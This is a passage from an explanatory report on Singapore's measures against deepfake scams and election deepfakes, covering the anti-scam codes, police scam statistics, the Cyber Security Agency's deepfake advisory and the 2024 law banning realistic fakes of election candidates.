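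Messaging services had an earlier deadline, 30 September 2026, to stop fake accounts from using officials' names or profile pictures. The S$4.9 million fraud began with this kind of impersonation, in a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the Secretary to the Cabinet. AsiaOne listed the seven services under this code as WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google's messaging app and Google Meet. The list does not include Zoom, where the scammers staged the meeting.

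Parliament also passed a law on 9 September that raises the maximum penalty for breaking a code or directive to S$10 million (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The Competent Authority will be able to impose the penalty itself after giving the company at least seven days to respond, and the company can appeal only to the Minister for Home Affairs. Goh defended the amount by asking members to imagine the losses if scammers repeated the S$4.9 million fraud on a large scale. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) lets the minister decide when the law takes effect.

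Another change allows a computer program to issue directions. Scammers can create websites, accounts and adverts faster than people can review them, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *First reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). Goh promised human review where the program is unsure, and audits of the websites it blocks. He cited the AI classifier that ScamShield has used since 2024 to assess content users send in, and said it had a high precision rate. This means that most of what the classifier flags is a scam, but precision doesn't measure how many scams it misses.

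The government had promised a separate code of practice on digitally manipulated content for 2025. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Threat Assessment of Coordinated Deepfake*, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's March 2026 answer to Parliament, lists powers against deepfakes but does not include the code among them. This suggests but does not prove that the code had not yet come out. The anti-scam codes are a partial substitute, since they cover deepfakes only when someone uses them for a scam or a cyberattack.

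### What the police figures can and cannot show

The Ministry of Home Affairs had no count of deepfake scams to give Parliament on 2 April 2024. A day later, a minister of state said the same of voice-cloning scams, in the ministry's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether Number of Artificial Intelligence Voice* (2024). The police publish detailed figures for all scams combined. The table combines the figures in the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* with the half-year totals for 2026.

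| | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scams, cases | 51,501 | 37,308 | 16,821 |
| All scams, losses | S$1,112.4m | S$913.1m | S$410.6m |
| Investment scams, cases | 6,814 | 5,462 | 2,256 |
| Investment scams, losses | S$320.7m | S$336.2m | S$169.8m |
| Impersonation of officials, cases | 1,504 | 3,363 | 1,363 |
| Impersonation of officials, losses | S$151.3m | S$242.9m | S$90.8m |

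These categories group scams by the story the victim heard. A loss that began with the fake Lee interview would be counted with investment scams that began with a stranger's text message. The Zoom fraud probably belongs under impersonation of officials, where it alone would make up about 5 per cent of the losses for the first half of 2026. The separate figure for cryptocurrency losses would also miss many victims of a clip like the fake Lee interview, because it leaves out people who paid a fake crypto platform from a bank account.

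Some deepfake scams may also be counted as business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a supplier or a senior colleague. Losses in this category rose from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million a year later, and the police now mention "digital manipulation" among the methods. But the category also includes ordinary email hacking, so the increase is not evidence that deepfake scams have surged.

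Total scam cases and losses fell while deepfakes were improving. This rules out deepfakes having driven up scams overall, at least among reported cases, but deepfake fraud could still have grown while other scams declined. A proper count of deepfake fraud would need a rule for cases in which a fake video attracted the victim and a caller then persuaded them over several weeks, since it is unclear how much of such a loss to attribute to the video.

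The figures are only slightly better evidence of whether the codes work. In 2025, cases on the services under the codes fell by 36.5 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for all scams, and the police took the reduction on online platforms as a sign that the codes worked. In the first half of 2026, cases on those services fell by 14.1 per cent and all scams by 14.4 per cent. Other measures, such as limits on SIM cards and on the bank accounts of people who help scammers, began at around the same time.

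### The three-step advisory, applied to the Lee clip

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its public advice on deepfakes in March 2024, citing the Lee video. The advisory has three steps: assess the message, analyse the audio and picture, and authenticate the content using tools.

Viewers can easily catch the clip at the first step, which is to check a message's source, context and aim. The context alone is enough, because the agency gives the example that public officials are unlikely to ask people to invest in a third party's scheme. The aim was also suspicious, since the presenter asked viewers to register through a link. The source is the hardest of the three to judge because the clip looked like a real programme on a real channel. Viewers had to consider who had posted it and ignore whose studio it showed.

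The second step is much weaker. The agency tells people to examine facial features, expression and eye movement, skin, background, and whether the sound matches the picture. If the scammers used lip-syncing, as seems likely, only the mouth and its match with the voice could have revealed the fake. The agency also begins its advisory by calling deepfakes "indistinguishable even to the trained eye", which is hard to reconcile with telling people what to look for.

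The third step would have helped very little in 2023. The agency admitted that detection tools for consumers were "still nascent", and instead suggested looking for the labels and watermarks that companies such as Meta and OpenAI planned to add to AI content. Fraudsters can use software that adds no label, so a missing label does not show that a video is real. The police, the government's Home Team Science and Technology Agency and the state-backed Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety were developing detectors for AI-generated audio and video, but the home affairs minister still told Parliament in May 2024, "It is difficult to pick up all cases". Comparing the clip with the official transcript of the interview would have worked better than any of these tools. The advisory recommends checking trusted sources, but only in its closing advice.

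So the objection is right about the second step, because people cannot rely on visual flaws as fakes improve. Checking for flaws can still help people reject a fake. A mechanical voice helped the retiree who saw Lee on YouTube in 2025. An obvious flaw is a good reason to stop watching, but the absence of flaws does not show that a video is genuine.

Checking the source and the request stays more reliable as deepfakes improve, because a scammer must still ask for money at some point. It works less well on fakes that contain no request, like the foreign policy videos, or on scams that include false confirmation, like the Zoom fraud. For a message that seems to come from someone the recipient knows, the advisory suggests contacting that person through another channel or asking about something only the two of them would know. Someone who can't contact a minister's office directly can call the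 ScamShield helpline and describe the request without first deciding whether the video is real.

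## The 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates

A separate Singaporean law, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024, or ELIONA, bans realistic fakes of candidates during an election. The government introduced the bill on 9 September 2024 and Parliament passed it on 15 October, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Measures against Digitally Manipulated Content and Deepfakes during Elections*. The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025) reported that the law took effect on 22 January 2025. It first applied in that year's general election, from the issue of the writ on 15 April until polls closed on 3 May.

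### Why the government wanted the law

Scam videos like the fake Lee interview were a minor part of the government's case for the law. In *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) cited "a worrying trend of malicious deepfakes" in Singapore, including some used for scams and extortion, but did not mention Lee.

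Josephine Teo, the minister, used an example similar to Lee's case to argue that a fake should not have to be very realistic to fall under the ban. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), she said that many MPs would find it incredible that a prime minister would give investment advice on social media, but that they had all met residents who had fallen for such scams. She did not say which video she meant.

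Teo's main argument came from elections abroad. In January 2024, automated calls with a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged Democrats from voting in the New Hampshire primary. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a politician discussing election rigging spread just before the vote, around the start of a period when the media may not discuss the election. The politician had led in the polls but lost. Teo said nobody could be certain that the recording made the difference. He Ting Ru (2024) said in her speech for the opposition Workers' Party, *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, that most political scientists had concluded that the recording did not decide the result on its own.

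Ministers could already order corrections under POFMA. After the election, Teo (2025) explained in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* that a correction usually leaves the falsehood online and does not reach everyone who saw it. A campaign also leaves very little time for a correction to reach voters.

### What section 61MA bans

The ban is in section 61MA of the main election statute. Elections Department Singapore's *Parliamentary Elections Act 1954* (1954) gives the text in force from 28 March 2025. An offence has these elements:

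- Someone publishes the content in Singapore during the election period, which runs from the issue of the writ to the close of polling.
- The content is or includes online election advertising about that election, and the publisher knew or should have known this.
- It contains a picture, a recording or a video of a candidate saying or doing something.
- The candidate did not say or do it, but the depiction is realistic enough that some members of the public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.
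- Someone made it wholly or partly with digitally generated or manipulated content.

Online election advertising is online material that can reasonably be regarded as intended to promote or harm the electoral prospects of a party or candidate. An ordinary unpaid post can qualify. The material need not name a party or candidate, and it can also have another purpose.

The ban also covers fakes made without AI, by dubbing or with Photoshop. Even a small change can be enough, as the Act's examples show. One is a video edited to add a long pause between two sentences that the candidate really said. In another, a candidate did promise to build public housing on "this land", but the editor has changed the setting from a vacant plot to a temple.

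The Act treats sharing and reposting as publishing. Boosting an old post counts as publishing it again that day, so a deepfake first posted before the writ of election can become illegal if someone boosts it afterwards. The Act also covers content from abroad if people in Singapore can see it.

Until nominations close, the ban protects only people who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the Returning Officer, the official who conducts the election, publish their names. After that, it protects every nominated candidate. A politician who keeps a candidacy secret is therefore unprotected from the start of the election period until nominations close, which took eight days in 2025.

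The ban does not apply to private or domestic messages, to election news from authorised news agencies, or to other cases that the regulations exempt. Anyone charged has a defence if they can show that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$1,000, 12 months in jail, or both.

Parliament passed section 61MA as worded in the *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2024), and the section in force has the same wording. The bill also added a matching ban to the law on presidential elections.

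### Corrective directions and the candidate's declaration

The Returning Officer can issue a corrective direction, which is an order to remove content, block access to it in Singapore or limit its spread. This is faster than a prosecution, which would usually come too late to help a candidate. The Returning Officer must reasonably believe that someone has committed the offence, and can send the order to the person who posted the fake, a party, a candidate, a social media company or an internet provider.

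A social media service that ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million. For anyone else, the maximum penalty is the same as for publishing the deepfake.

The process normally starts when the candidate in the fake asks for a direction and declares that the depiction is false. Teo said the law relies on candidates because the government is unlikely to know what someone said in private. Officials also examine the file, using tools such as AlchemiX, which compares a suspect video with a recording of the speaker's real voice (Teo, 2024, *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*). The Returning Officer can act without a declaration, but Teo said this would happen only in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

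A candidate who knowingly makes a false or misleading declaration commits an "illegal practice", the election law's term for a class of campaign offences. A conviction can bring a fine of up to S$2,000 and a bar on standing for Parliament or the presidency, and the candidate can lose a seat already won.

### The December 2023 clip as a test case

The table compares the fake Lee interview with a hypothetical version to show what separates fraud from an election falsehood. The hypothetical version appears after the writ of election is issued, when Lee is a nominated candidate, and the fake Lee also tells viewers to vote for the governing People's Action Party to keep the trading platform open to all.

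| Element | The clip of December 2023 | The invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Published in Singapore during an election period | No, there was no election | Yes |
| Online election advertising | No, it promoted a trading platform | Yes, because of the added line |
| Publisher knew or should have known this | Does not arise | Yes, the appeal for votes is explicit |
| Depicts a candidate | No, without an election Lee was not one | Yes |
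| False but believable | Yes | Yes |
| Digitally generated or manipulated | Yes | Yes |

The ban would not have covered the December 2023 deepfake even if the law had existed then. No election was under way, so Lee was not a candidate, and the clip, which promoted a crypto scam, was not election advertising.

The invented version meets every element, even though the scammer only wants money. Under the Act, the test is what the content can reasonably be regarded as intended to do, and a second purpose does not exclude it. The invented version would probably break other election rules too. Only parties, candidates and election agents, or people with their written authority, may publish paid election adverts online, as Singapore Law Watch's *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* explains. Foreigners may not publish election advertising at all.

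The original clip, with no added line, would be a harder case if someone posted it during an election in which Lee was standing. It could damage him if voters believed it, but the ban applies only to content that can be regarded as intended to win or lose votes. A pitch for a trading robot is hard to regard that way, so the ban probably would not apply, and the police would have to use the Online Criminal Harms Act.

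Something similar happened in 2025. The Star's *Deepfakes target election* (2025) reports that on 20 April, during the election period, the police warned of investment adverts and posts that politicians seemed to endorse. The police called them investment scams, and their warning was about people's money.

Lee responded to the December 2023 deepfake by posting the clip with a warning. Read literally, the 2024 ban could cover a candidate who did the same to expose an election fake, unless the regulations provide an exemption. Reposting counts as publishing, a warning label does not exempt a fake, and the defence protects only people who did not know the content was false. A prosecution seems unlikely, but describing the fake in words would be safer.

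### How long the ban lasts and whom it protects

MPs supported the bill unanimously, though several thought it too narrow. He Ting Ru and Yip Hon Weng wanted a longer ban. He Ting Ru argued that deception can sway opinion well before the writ of election is issued, especially as the deadline for an election approaches and its date becomes easier to guess.

South Korea's ban starts 90 days before an election, and Teo said its election commission had taken down 388 deepfakes. She said Singapore could not count back from polling day because nobody knows the date until the writ of election is issued. This is a good reason not to copy the 90-day rule, but a ban could start at an earlier public step, such as the publication of new constituency boundaries. For deepfakes outside the election period, she pointed to the planned code of practice on manipulated content.

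The South Korean ban is also wider and harsher than Singapore's, covering all campaign videos that use AI-generated content, with up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (almost S$50,000). Brazil bans synthetic election propaganda that would harm or favour a candidate, and can cancel a candidate's registration or remove a winner from office. Teo said Singapore had considered temporarily banning all political deepfakes but decided against it because there was nothing inherently wrong with, for example, using AI to improve the background of a campaign picture.

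Singapore's law applies even to deepfakes that flatter a candidate. He Ting Ru asked about videos from India's election in which AI made candidates appear to speak languages they do not know. Teo said the ban would cover an AI-generated video of a candidate reading a speech, even if a person had written the words. A campaign team could therefore break the law with such a video of its own candidate.

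Two MPs from the governing party, Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Vikram Nair, asked why the ban left out other people, such as a celebrity who falsely appears to endorse a candidate. Teo asked how influential such a person would have to be, and who would decide. She preferred to let the people concerned correct the record themselves. Influence is hard to judge, but the law could have avoided that question by covering realistic fakes of any real person in election advertising. The Returning Officer would then have many more cases to check.

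### Labels, satire, news and private chats

Labelling a fake "made with AI" does not make it legal. Teo argued that some viewers would miss the label and that others could remove it before sharing the video.

The law has no exemption for satire. Teo said that memes and caricatures would be safe as long as they were unrealistic and did not mislead people about what a candidate had said or done. This protects cartoons but not necessarily deadpan parody, because the test is whether some members of the public would reasonably believe the content. In 2025, Teo cited a Cyber Security Agency of Singapore finding that only one in four people could tell deepfakes from genuine videos. As deepfake generators improve, satirists will have to make their jokes more obvious to stay within the law.

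He Ting Ru objected most strongly to the exemption for news agencies. She said that many readers skim headlines and pictures, so a report that reproduces a fake could spread it as real news, and that journalists can report the facts without reproducing it. She also objected that the exemption would create a "two-tier media landscape", since it covers only holders of a newspaper permit or broadcasting licence. Teo answered that news outlets already print images from scams to help people recognise them, and that He's own proposal for educational videos would probably need such images too. That is a fair defence of showing fakes, but it does not justify giving newspapers more freedom to show them than unlicensed fact-checking sites.

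He also feared that people would use private chats to get around the ban, as the Slovak recording had spread on Telegram channels. Under the Act, officials must consider how many people in Singapore can see a message, what limits access, and how the members know each other. A login requirement does not count as a limit. A family chat is therefore exempt, while a large group that anyone can join is not. The ban would also not cover a fake that passes through hundreds of small private groups.

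### Who decides what is fake

Yip and others asked for assurance that enforcement would be impartial. Teo pointed out that the same tests, period and protections apply to every candidate, and that officials do not have to judge whether a fake helps or harms anyone. The government would also publicly announce corrective directions. These rules limit the room for bias, but someone must still apply them, and under the Act a minister appoints the Returning Officer.

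People who think a direction is wrong can send evidence to the Returning Officer and then ask a court for judicial review. The 2025 campaign lasted only nine days, so if the Returning Officer had mistakenly ordered a genuine video taken down, a court might well not have ruled until after the vote.

Hany Soh raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest politician gains when deepfakes are common enough to make denials of genuine recordings believable. Teo answered that officials would make their own technical check and that false declarations carried penalties. The possible loss of a seat strongly deters candidates from asking the Returning Officer to remove a real recording. But the offence covers only statements in a formal request, so this penalty does not apply to a candidate who tells reporters that a real recording is fake.

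### The 2025 general election

The law protects only candidates, so it did not cover former President Halimah Yacob. On 15 April 2025, as the election period began, she said on Facebook that a deepfake showed her criticising the government in an imitation of her voice. She said she would go to the police. She did not share the clip, to avoid spreading it further, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Halimah Yacob files police report over deepfake criticising government* (2025).

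Halimah had left office in 2023 without seeking re-election, according to Iau's *Singapore ex-president Halimah Yacob to file police report over anti-government deepfake video*. Because she was not a candidate in 2025, Section 61MA did not protect her, although she saw the video as an attempt to influence voters. She corrected the record herself, as Teo had recommended for people the ban did not cover. The authorities could still use POFMA.

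AI videos about politicians were spreading before the writ for the 2025 election was issued. Siew (2025), in *Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?*, described a TikTok clip of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's late founding prime minister, climbing out of his grave. Another showed the opposition politician Chee Soon Juan confronting Prime Minister Wong in public.

CNA found 73 AI videos related to the election or Wong posted on TikTok from 15 to 19 April, compared with 64 from 14 March to 14 April, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The rate rose from about two a day to almost 15.

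Only 11 videos contained generated or manipulated images of prospective candidates and so might have broken the law. Wong appeared in seven of them. The count rises to 27 if it includes videos that combined real footage of prospective candidates with AI presenters or voice-overs. Some of the 73 were obvious jokes that showed politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume.

The most viewed of the 11 had more than 70,000 plays. It combined an AI portrait of Wong with a computer-generated Thai voice-over, under a caption correctly stating that Parliament had been dissolved. It is doubtful that this video was illegal, since a narrator speaking over a portrait does not necessarily make Wong appear to say or do anything.

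Later in April, more than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, many using AI-generated pictures to pose as Singaporeans, spread misleading posts about political parties. Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025) reported that the ministry was watching the accounts for signs of foreign interference. Section 61MA covers only depictions of candidates, so the pictures of invented voters alone would not have broken it.

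In July, Teo said that Singapore had not seen a surge in serious misinformation or malicious synthetic content. People had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voice-overs, and many users had questioned suspicious posts. This fits the TikTok examples, but Teo was responsible for the law and gave no figures. No figures have come to light for the number of requests candidates made under the new section or corrective directions the Returning Officer issued. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the law deterred people from making deepfakes of candidates or whether few people had wanted to make them.
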